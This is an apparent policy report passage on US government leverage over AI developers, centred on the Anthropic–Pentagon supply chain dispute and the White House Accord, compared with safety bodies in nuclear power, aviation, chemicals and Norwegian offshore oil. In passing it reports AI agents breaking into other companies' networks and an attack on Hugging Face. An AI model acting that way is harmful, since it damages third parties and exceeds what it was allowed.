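| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
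| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, by two votes to one |
| Does the statute require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic is void, and agencies may not enforce Trump's order | The Pentagon may keep Anthropic's products out of its systems and supply chain |

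The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk from before the dispute reached the press, and Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion. Anthropic also had no chance to correct the memo's mistakes about how Claude works. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

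The D.C. Circuit mainly considered whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. In September the majority pointed to Claude's refusals at one agency and Anthropic's objections to a possible operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad motives, because it thought a model could be a risk whatever its developer intended. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute required malice.

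The two rulings conflict on free speech, but their statutory holdings are compatible because they concern different laws. The practical result is awkward for everyone who sells to the military. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government "only had to win once" to put contractors that use Claude at risk.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the petition was still pending, and Morse expected the full court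 to accept it because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The dispute has not ruined Anthropic. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. The company listed its shares in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. But the California court suspended the harshest measures within a month, so these figures are weak evidence of what a full ban would have done. A smaller developer might also have been unable to pay for two lawsuits against the government.

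### Anthropic stays in the safety arrangements

Anthropic kept its agreement with the US testing centre throughout the dispute, even though the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, removed Anthropic's products from some of its own systems in March. Anthropic also signed the Accord four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit. A company can therefore be in open conflict with one department and still work on safety with another.

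This is weaker evidence that the cooperation is undamaged. Outsiders cannot see whether Anthropic still sends its models as early, or explains them as fully, as it did before February. Its reasons for signing the Accord are also unclear. Anthropic had long supported outside testing and may have agreed with the text. But it was also preparing to sell shares while fighting the government in court, so it may not have wanted to be the only leading developer missing from the president's photograph.

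Under the Accord, Anthropic also has to deal again with the officials who designated it a supply chain risk, since Hegseth and Michael both sit on the Super Intelligence Force. Michael is building the Force's incident-reporting system, so Anthropic may have to report its worst failures to him, even though he described the company as hostile in a memo. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

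Other officials seem to want better relations. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration not fully united on Anthropic. This should worry a developer that relies on a promise from the Commerce Department, because the Pentagon may not feel bound by it.

### Other levers

**Export licences for chips.** In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to make them. The publicly known terms did not require either company to cooperate on AI safety, but the deal showed that the administration would trade a national security licence for something unrelated to security. Nvidia still needed such licences when it later signed the Accord.

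The June 2026 export controls on two of Anthropic's models were more closely connected to safety. According to Harris and Cho, the controls required Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to the models, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers. An export rule can thus work as a general ban if a company cannot quickly check its users' nationality.

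**Public equity stakes.** In August 2025, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that it had already awarded but not yet paid. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign over his business ties with China. The announced terms had no link to AI safety. A stake in an AI developer would create a problem for a joint safety body, because the government would profit from sales of a model that its own testers might find dangerous.

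**Procurement rules.** On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause. Here the government did use its leverage on a safety matter, but against the suppliers' safeguards. The order was also effective, as xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed by 1 May to let the Pentagon use their AI on classified systems.

**Federal investigations.** On 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. According to Axios, the inquiry is about safety and had been under way for weeks. It began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it. There is no public evidence that the FTC used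 the inquiry to get companies to sign the Accord, or that signing protected any of them.

The FTC can make voluntary promises riskier for companies. It enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, which it has long applied to companies that broke their own published privacy policies. It could try the same argument against a developer that falsely advertised its compliance with the Accord. This would make the Accord somewhat more enforceable, but it would also give companies a reason to promise as little as possible. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so companies that discuss their safety problems there are talking to the head of an agency that is investigating them.

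### When persuasion becomes a threat

American officials may criticise a company and urge it to change its behaviour, but the First Amendment bars them from threatening it to suppress speech they dislike, even if they never issue a formal order.

The Supreme Court established this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission on "morality in youth" that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but in its letters it thanked distributors for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers visited afterwards to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threat to have them prosecuted.

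*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the rule to pressure through a third party. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's chief insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had privately offered in 2018 to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Lower courts had looked at an official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The Court treated these factors as useful guides rather than a checklist.

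If a White House aide asks a developer to delay a report on its model's flaws because hackers could exploit them, that is persuasion. It probably becomes a threat if the aide adds that the company's export licence is waiting for a signature. Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's claim that its dispute with Anthropic concerned only a contract, not speech.

Companies would find this rule difficult to use in a joint safety body, where much of the work is classified or informal. An aide who makes a threat by phone leaves no document. In a classified case, the government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, and employees with a security clearance may be unable to tell their own company's lawyers what an official said. Anthropic's evidence was unusually good because the president and the defence secretary had published their reasons on social media. If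 Hegseth had let the contract lapse and quietly called a few contractors, Lin would have had much less evidence to consider.

Causation is also hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts, and the users could not trace the removals to the officials. An AI company that keeps a finding secret after a call from federal officials will usually have commercial reasons to do so as well.

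The First Amendment also does not cover every official demand. A request to hand over a model or accept an extra test may not involve speech. Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer, but Lin decided that this did not help the Pentagon, because banning other companies from dealing with Anthropic went far beyond a customer's decision to stop buying. A successful lawsuit may not bring compensation either. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's damages claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

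### What it costs a safety body

A joint body learns about many dangers only because companies report them. If companies expect officials to use the reports against them, they will report mainly what outsiders already know, such as incidents whose victims have complained. The body would then hear very little about near misses inside a laboratory, which often reveal a danger before it causes harm. Legal protection for reporting can reduce this fear, but it would have to cover the loss of contracts and licences as well as prosecution.

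A company's general warnings about AI can also be used against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, citing the company's own statements about the threats that advanced models pose. The argument is fair, since a developer that calls its technology dangerous should expect that its customers may agree. But a competitor's lawyer could reasonably conclude that publishing fewer warnings is safer.

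Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations made a related point to the court in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can keep a commitment to safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. Their reasoning doesn't depend on their politics, although two of them, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, served Democratic presidents and might be expected to oppose this administration. Contractors' trade associations expressed similar fears in the California case.

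Political use of safety findings can also make the public ignore them. On 28 February, the day after the president called Anthropic a danger to national security, Claude was the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. Some people probably downloaded it out of curiosity or to protest against the Pentagon, but the president's warning did not deter them. If the testing centre now published a critical report on Claude, many readers would wonder whether it reflected the tests or the feud, especially since the White House had removed a director of the centre who used to work for Anthropic. They would be just as suspicious of a favourable report on a company close to the president.

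### The case for leverage

A government with no leverage would have trouble getting companies to agree to much, since testing and audits put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals refuse them. The Swedish basic agreement of 1938 was reached under the threat of regulation, and a binding law backs the European code. The AI companies might never have agreed to dates for hiring auditors if they had not wanted contracts, licences and the president's goodwill. On this view, a voluntary body would be only a discussion group if companies did not depend on the state.

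This is largely right, but it depends on what officials threaten and why. A threat to legislate on testing if companies refuse to be tested concerns the same subject, applies to all of them, and ends when they comply. A threat to one company's unrelated business does none of these things. Leaving the joint body, as Swedish employers left their boards in 1991, wouldn't remove that threat, because a developer would still need export licences.

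A threat also works only if giving in will avert it. Lin read one of the government's filings as conceding that Anthropic would have faced the measures even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 February, because officials would still have suspected the company of secretly altering Claude. If she read it correctly, a company in the same position would have had little reason to give in.

Officials can also use this leverage for whatever aim they have. They might use a developer's dependence on the state to persuade it to accept an auditor, but they can also use it to persuade the developer to drop a safeguard. In the best-documented American case, the Pentagon used it to demand that Anthropic remove two safeguards.

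## Joint safety bodies in nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and offshore oil

Pentagon officials threatened Anthropic's other business to win an argument about military use. In some industries, companies are mutual hostages because any one company's failure, such as a bad accident, can badly hurt or even ruin the others. This gives them all a reason to keep one another in line. Unlike the parties in Williamson's theory, these companies don't give hostages on purpose.

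One company's failure can lower its rivals' share prices. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cite research in which a drug recall by one company cost a portfolio of 50 rivals about 1 per cent of its value. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company with the faulty cars. Barnett and King compare an industry's reputation to a shared fishery that one careless member can spoil for everyone. Rivals suffer when outsiders can't tell careful firms from careless ones, or find it easier to punish them all. The US government once charged every chemical producer for cleaning up toxic waste dumps because it could not work out who had filled them.

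### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but utilities with no connection to the plant lost market value, and public opposition to nuclear power hardened. Nine months later, nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its founding chairman told the political scientist Joseph Rees that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Rees took the title of his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) from this remark, and in it he judged the institute a surprising success.

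Insurance law makes nuclear operators financial hostages of one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys private insurance for its own plant. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator in the country must contribute for each reactor it owns. The maximum contribution per reactor was $5 million in 1979 and is now about $158 million, so a company with four reactors could owe more than $600 million for an accident at another company's plant.

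INPO belongs to the industry, and the government has no seat on its board, which consists mainly of chief executives. In 2011 it covered 26 utilities with 104 reactors. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) wanted the oil industry to copy INPO's inspections, and described them in detail in *Changing Business as Usual*. INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one visit. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing the report. Its work includes watching operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO passes useful lessons on to all the plants without naming the plant where the problem occurred.

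INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president meets the chief executives in private and reads out every grade. About 40 per cent of plants get a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent get a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s. Only the chief executives and site managers see the results. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear reactors, but was less clear about two of his coal units.

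Insurance adds some pressure on executives who don't mind embarrassment. The operators own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants and takes INPO's assessments into account. Devanney, an opinionated blogger on nuclear power, claims that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get, which would make membership largely compulsory in practice.

The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backs up INPO's peer pressure. INPO meets it four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting much improvement. Peer pressure worked there only after the NRC shut the plant down in March 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company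 a damning report on its management, and the two top executives left early in 1988.

American reactors have a good record since 1979. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and about once a year by the mid-1990s. Reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90 per cent since the early 2000s. Both figures measure reliability as well as safety, though a plant that often shuts down automatically is usually unsafe.

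It is hard to know how much of this was INPO's doing. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and the operators gained experience. INPO's inspectors and the NRC's both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin lining to hold back the pressure.

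The NRC's cuts to inspections may be the start of a natural experiment. On 25 March 2026 it voted for changes that, together with others, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing the reorganisation behind the cuts. The plants will also take over their own security drills by 2028, with the NRC watching, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC argues that the plants have performed well for 25 years and that some inspections found very little. But if Rees is right, the plants performed well partly because the NRC was watching, so their record is weak evidence that it can watch less.

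AI developers could copy the private meetings more easily than the conditions around them. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* objected in 2011 that the oil industry was more fragmented than the nuclear one, with more varied technology, more trouble from antitrust law and more trade secrets to lose. Fragmentation is not much of a problem among the leading AI developers, but antitrust law and trade secrets are. Most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so one could teach another to run a reactor better without losing customers, but OpenAI can hardly do the same for Anthropic because the two compete for customers.

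### Aviation

Airlines share a great deal of safety information even though they compete for customers. In 1996 a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, and a TWA jet exploded off New York, killing 230. A White House commission under Vice President Al Gore responded in February 1997 by setting a goal of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent within ten years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, started work on that goal the same year.

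The companies and unions contribute data and people who know how crews fly in practice. The FAA contributes its own data and research, and gives the others a say in its priorities. *Safer Skies*, an account by the pilots' union ALPA, describes two kinds of joint team. An analysis team studies past accidents of one type, such as crews flying working aircraft into hillsides, and looks for anything that could have prevented them. An implementation team then works out how to put the best ideas into practice. CAST compares the measures by how much risk they remove and what they cost. It decides by consensus, and its members adopt the measures voluntarily, according to slides published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

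CAST cannot fine an airline that ignores an agreed measure, but the FAA can make the measure compulsory and sometimes has. In 2000 it ordered airlines to install equipment that warns pilots of terrain ahead, which was also one of CAST's most important measures.

CAST reported that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent, slightly more than the goal, but the goal and the result measure slightly different things. In 1997 the commission wanted fewer fatal accidents per flight. CAST's figure is for fatality risk, which also depends on how many of the people on board die. A crash that kills one passenger in a hundred counts as a fatal accident on the first measure but adds very little to the second.

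CAST also shares the credit for the fall from 1998 to 2008. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* attributes it to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". These contributions would be hard to separate. For example, CAST recommended the terrain warnings, the FAA required them, and new aircraft came with them anyway. CAST did at least focus on major causes of fatal accidents. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a 2000 review by Congress's audit office, found that the programme addressed problems behind more than three-quarters of the fatal commercial accidents from 1988 to 1997.

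Fatal airline accidents have become so rare that the death rate varies widely from year to year. CAST's next goal was to halve the risk again between 2010 and 2025. FAA figures show that annual deaths never exceeded 0.76 per 100 million people on board in the five years to 2020. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac in Washington, killing 67 people, 64 of them on the airliner. American airlines carry roughly a billion people a year, so the collision raised the annual rate to about 6 per 100 million.

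The collision is also a reason to doubt that collecting data is enough. The National Transportation Safety Board found records of 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came close to each other near that airport, but nobody had acted on the pattern. CAST's older teams have since moved into a new U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which is supposed to combine data better and involve senior executives more in decisions, according to SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*.

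Much of the data comes from people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes the names before anyone else sees the reports.

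A pilot who breaks a rule and files a report within ten days avoids a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. This immunity applies only if the mistake was not deliberate, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first violation in five years. Many airlines also have a second programme, in which the FAA, the airline and the union each appoint one person to a panel, and the three must agree on how to handle each report. A Pentagon official is building the Super Intelligence Force's incident-reporting system. So far it looks more like the system the FAA ran itself in 1975 than the one NASA began running in 1976.

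CAST's work did not prevent the failures in Boeing's delegated certification of the 737 MAX, which happened while CAST was reporting some of its best years. CAST studied accidents across many airlines and was not responsible for checking one manufacturer's new design.

### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry already had a poor reputation, and favourable opinion of it in the United States fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Canadian companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the American manufacturers' association adopted it a few years later as a condition of membership.

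Responsible Care is a private programme in which neither government nor unions have a seat, so it is a joint safety body only in a loose sense. Members promise to follow ten principles and six codes, which together contain more than 100 management practices, and may benefit from any good reputation the programme earns. The codes require a company to have a programme for reducing pollution, for example, but each company decides how much to reduce. Originally, companies also assessed their own compliance in a yearly report that the chief executive signed. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but by 2000 it had never done so for breaking the codes.

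King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used the government's register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996, which gave them 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Some 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996. Their method had four steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
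2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit. The formula was *E\** = *α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*², where *s* is the plant's size in employees.
3. They took the gap between a plant's actual emissions and this estimate, and averaged the gaps across each firm, giving bigger plants more weight. A positive score meant a firm was dirtier than its peers.
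4. They compared how fast the scores of members and non-members changed from year to year, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the firm was.

Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. Dirtier firms were also more likely to have joined, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's good reputation. The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the faster progress after 1990 came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside pressure towards the firms that stayed out.

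The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the period, so that test was weak. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

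Membership may have a different effect on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership cut accidents by 69 per cent, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Because firms choose whether to join, they used the regulatory pressure that firms faced over pollution, which made joining more likely. The estimate assumes that this pressure affected accidents only through membership, which is debatable, since a firm under pressure might also replace old equipment. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Some benefit is still plausible, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

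The programme did help the companies' reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to the others after Bhopal than before, and that this harm shrank after Responsible Care began. Judging by the emissions data, the programme seems to have helped more by changing what people thought of its members than by changing what the members did. Members also seem to have faced lighter government oversight. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) found that federal workplace-safety inspectors made fewer planned visits to members' plants, and may have been more lenient when they did visit.

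When the press reported King and Lenox's results, the association said it had already changed the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a spokesman pointed to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member had to have an outside certifier check its management system, a remedy similar to one King and Lenox had suggested.

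Third-party certification doesn't seem to have worked, at least up to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members' and non-members' plants, 1,136 in all, before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) made a similar comparison of emissions at 821 plants and also found no discernible effect. Both studies could have missed a small effect, but a large one would probably have shown up.

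One likely reason is that certifiers check whether a company has a proper system for managing safety and pollution, and a company can run an excellent system with modest targets. A company must have its headquarters and a fraction of its plants certified, according to *Responsible Care*, a page by the certifier SRI Quality System Registrar. The association, the American Chemistry Council, now reports that nearly 1,200 facilities have gone through outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 per cent since 2017. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), the source of these figures, gives none for non-members.

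This is the least encouraging of the four cases for the White House Accord, whose external auditors will also check whether a company's own controls work as the company intended. King has argued that successful programmes need more than an outside checker. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he adds that someone has to be able to discipline members, through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that members need a place to negotiate new rules.

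### Offshore oil in Norway

Norway's Safety Forum includes the regulator, employers and unions, as CAST does but INPO and Responsible Care do not. The regulator, Havtil (called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024), chairs it. The energy ministry attends as an observer, according to Havtil's *The Safety Forum's mandate and strategic priorities*. For the Forum's 25th anniversary in 2025, Havtil's head, Knudsen (2025), described it in *Sikkerhetsforum 25 år* as a place for sharing knowledge and spotting new risks.

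In the late 1990s, the unions said that cost-cutting was making the platforms more dangerous, while the companies said that safety was improving. Each side had its own figures. The regulator responded with RNNP, a yearly survey of risk across the whole industry that combines incident reports with worker questionnaires. The parties still argue about how to interpret the survey, but they now mostly use the same numbers.

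At the Forum's meeting on 25 March 2026, Havtil presented the results for 2025, including 32 incidents that could have led to a major accident, and published them later the same day (Havtil, *Møtereferat*, 2026). For a related report on spills, members got a week to comment before publication (Havtil, *Referat fra Sikkerhetsforums møte 10. september 2025*, 2025). A week's preview gives companies an opportunity to soften bad news, but a company that wanted a number removed would have to ask in front of the unions, which get the same preview and would want the number kept.

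The companies share information about their operations, the unions report what their members see on the platforms, and both get an early say in what the regulator does. The Forum itself imposes no penalties, but Havtil can order a company to fix a problem or stop an activity, and Norwegian law lets workers' safety delegates halt dangerous work themselves.

Ragnar Rosness and Ulla Forseth's 2014 study of this system, "Boxing and Dancing", takes its title from a phrase in research on trade unions. It argues that the parties switch between open conflict and cooperation, and that the system needs both. A union has to cooperate to get the company's data, but if it only cooperated, it would soon have little to tell the regulator that the company hadn't already said. The parties can fight without ending their cooperation because they have separate places for each. For example, the union Lederne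 had a representative at the Forum's meeting in January 2026. In April its wage talks with the oil companies broke down, along with those of two other unions, and went to state mediation to avoid a strike, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norway Oil Firms Turn to Mediation to Avoid Strike and Output Disruption*.

Serious incidents in Norway's offshore industry are well below the level of the early 2000s. As with INPO, it is unclear how much the Safety Forum contributed, because the whole industry takes part and there is no comparison group. Better equipment and strict law may explain much of the improvement.

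Cooperation may also have made the regulator too patient. In January 2019 Norway's Auditor General reported that the authority's supervision had had limited effect in the cases examined. The authority often failed to check whether companies had fixed the problems it found, and it was slow to use its stronger powers. One case was Goliat, a platform in the Barents Sea where workers had warned about electrical equipment that might ignite gas. Companies know that a regulator that depends on trust has a reason to try talking again before it issues an order.

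The trust is under some strain. A recent joint report by the parties found a high level of safety, but the unions complained that the relationship was under growing pressure, according to NITO, an engineers' union. The parties agreed that their cooperation was crucial, but not on how much needed to change. Cost-cutting is part of the dispute, as it was when the Forum started.

### Negotiating the rules themselves

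In all four industries, the government kept the power to write binding rules. American agencies have also tried negotiating rules. Under a procedure Congress wrote into law in 1990, an agency can bring companies, campaign groups and others together to agree on the text of a regulation before proposing it. Supporters expected this to be quicker than the usual process and to prevent lawsuits, because people rarely sue over a rule they helped to write.

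Cary Coglianese, a law professor, checked both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). At the Environmental Protection Agency, which had used the procedure more than most agencies, negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average and other rules took 3 years, a difference too small to mean much. Six of the agency's 12 negotiated rules (50 per cent) ended up in court, compared with 35 per cent of significant rules under two major environmental laws and 26 per cent of the agency's rules overall. Negotiation can create its own disputes, for example about who gets a seat or whether the agency kept to the deal.

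Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped to invent the procedure, replied in 2000 that Coglianese's count was flawed. In some of the slow cases, he said, the negotiators never reached agreement, or the agency set the agreed text aside to work on something else. Harter calculated that without these cases, negotiation shortened the process by about a third. He also argued that the lawsuits were mostly minor and that the parties settled or dropped many of them. Coglianese answered that conventional rules also had minor lawsuits and delays, so it was unfair to discount them only for negotiated rules.

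Coglianese is more convincing on what makes a fair comparison, though 12 rules is a very small sample, and agencies may have chosen to negotiate the ones they expected trouble with. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin defended the procedure on different grounds. They interviewed participants in both kinds of rulemaking, and those who had negotiated were more satisfied and thought they had learned more. That is useful to an agency that knows less than the companies do, but it is a weaker benefit than the one the procedure's supporters had promised.

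### How AI compares

AI companies are only partly hostage to one another's mistakes. When a developer's agents break into another company's network, worried customers can move to a rival, which may even profit. But the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers several laboratories at once, and a law passed after a disaster would probably bind them all. Accidents at one chemical company harmed the others more after Bhopal than before it, so a single catastrophe could also quickly make AI companies more vulnerable to one another's accidents. Now that Anthropic has joined Google, Meta and Nvidia on the stock market, researchers could look for early signs of this by testing, as Barnett and King did, whether an incident at one developer lowers the others' share prices. If it does, investors at least think the incident will hurt the other companies too.

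| | Nuclear power: INPO | Aviation: CAST | Chemicals: Responsible Care | Offshore oil: Safety Forum | AI: the Accord and the US testing agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Very strong since 1979 | Strong, as a crash can put people off flying | Strong after Bhopal, weaker later | Strong within Norway | Partial, as customers can switch to a rival |
| Agreed measures of safety | INPO's grades, plus counts of shutdowns | Fatality risk | A public emissions register, but the codes set no targets | The yearly RNNP survey | None yet |
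| Regulator with power | The NRC can close a plant | The FAA can ground aircraft | Environmental and workplace regulators, outside the programme | Havtil can stop an activity | No dedicated regulator; Commerce has used export controls |
| Insurance | Operators share the cost of a large accident, and their insurer uses INPO's assessments | Separate from CAST | Separate from the programme | Separate from the Forum | Neither arrangement requires it |
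| Seat for workers or the public | None | Pilots' and other unions | None, only advisory panels | Unions | None |

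## Conditions under which cooperation holds

AI companies suffer less from one another's accidents than nuclear operators do, so they need another reason to accept costly safety measures. That reason is usually fear of a law that would cost them more.

### The decision to join

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this choice in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator offers a polluting firm a voluntary standard. If the firm refuses, the legislature may or may not pass a law. The firm accepts if

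*V* ≤ *p* × *L*

where *V* is the cost of the voluntary standard, *L* is the cost of complying with the law, and *p* is the chance that the law passes. If the law would cost the firm 100 and has a 40 per cent chance, the firm will accept any standard that costs up to 40. At a 10 per cent chance, its limit is 10.

The regulator also has a minimum it will accept, because it could refuse a deal and hope that the law passes. Suppose the law would bring safety worth 200, or 2 for every 1 the firm spends. A voluntary standard would bring 2.5 for every 1, because the firm can choose the cheapest method. If the law has a 40 per cent chance of passing, a regulator that cares only about safety can expect 0.4 × 200 = 80 from waiting, so it wants the firm to spend at least 32. Any standard that costs between 32 and 40 suits both sides, and where they settle in that range depends on their bargaining power.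 At a 10 per cent chance, the range is 8 to 10, and even a standard at the top of it brings safety worth only 25, an eighth of what the law would bring.

A voluntary agreement can be better than waiting for legislation and still be much worse than the legislation itself. Segerson and Miceli concluded that such agreements could improve or weaken environmental protection, depending partly on bargaining power and the strength of the legislative threat. They also considered subsidies, which can persuade a firm to accept more than the threat alone would. Governments can offer AI companies contracts or classified information about security threats for the same purpose.

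This explains why the terms of the White House Accord are so undemanding. Trump has ruled out federal regulation, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. The Great American AI Act would have faced difficulties even without his opposition. Hashim reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats did not want to hand Republicans a win before the midterm elections and that Republican leaders were also said to be sceptical. The elections are now over, but the dispute about overriding state laws continues.

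Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary access in the June executive order with a compulsory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). If a developer expects the compulsory review to cost it $200 million in delays and gives the bill a 5 per cent chance of passing, it should accept a voluntary review that costs it no more than $10 million.

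An incident can change these odds quickly. After AI agents broke into other companies' systems, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. A government will probably get less if it negotiates just before a serious incident than just after one, so a short agreement, which it can renegotiate sooner, may be better for it than a long one.

The model treats the industry as a single firm, but in a group of six, each company may hope that the other five will do enough to prevent legislation. In 2008, Segerson and Na Li Dawson found that some firms may still join and meet the target while the rest free-ride. Microsoft and Amazon have not promised to hire an auditor under the Accord, yet they are as free from federal regulation as the companies that signed it.

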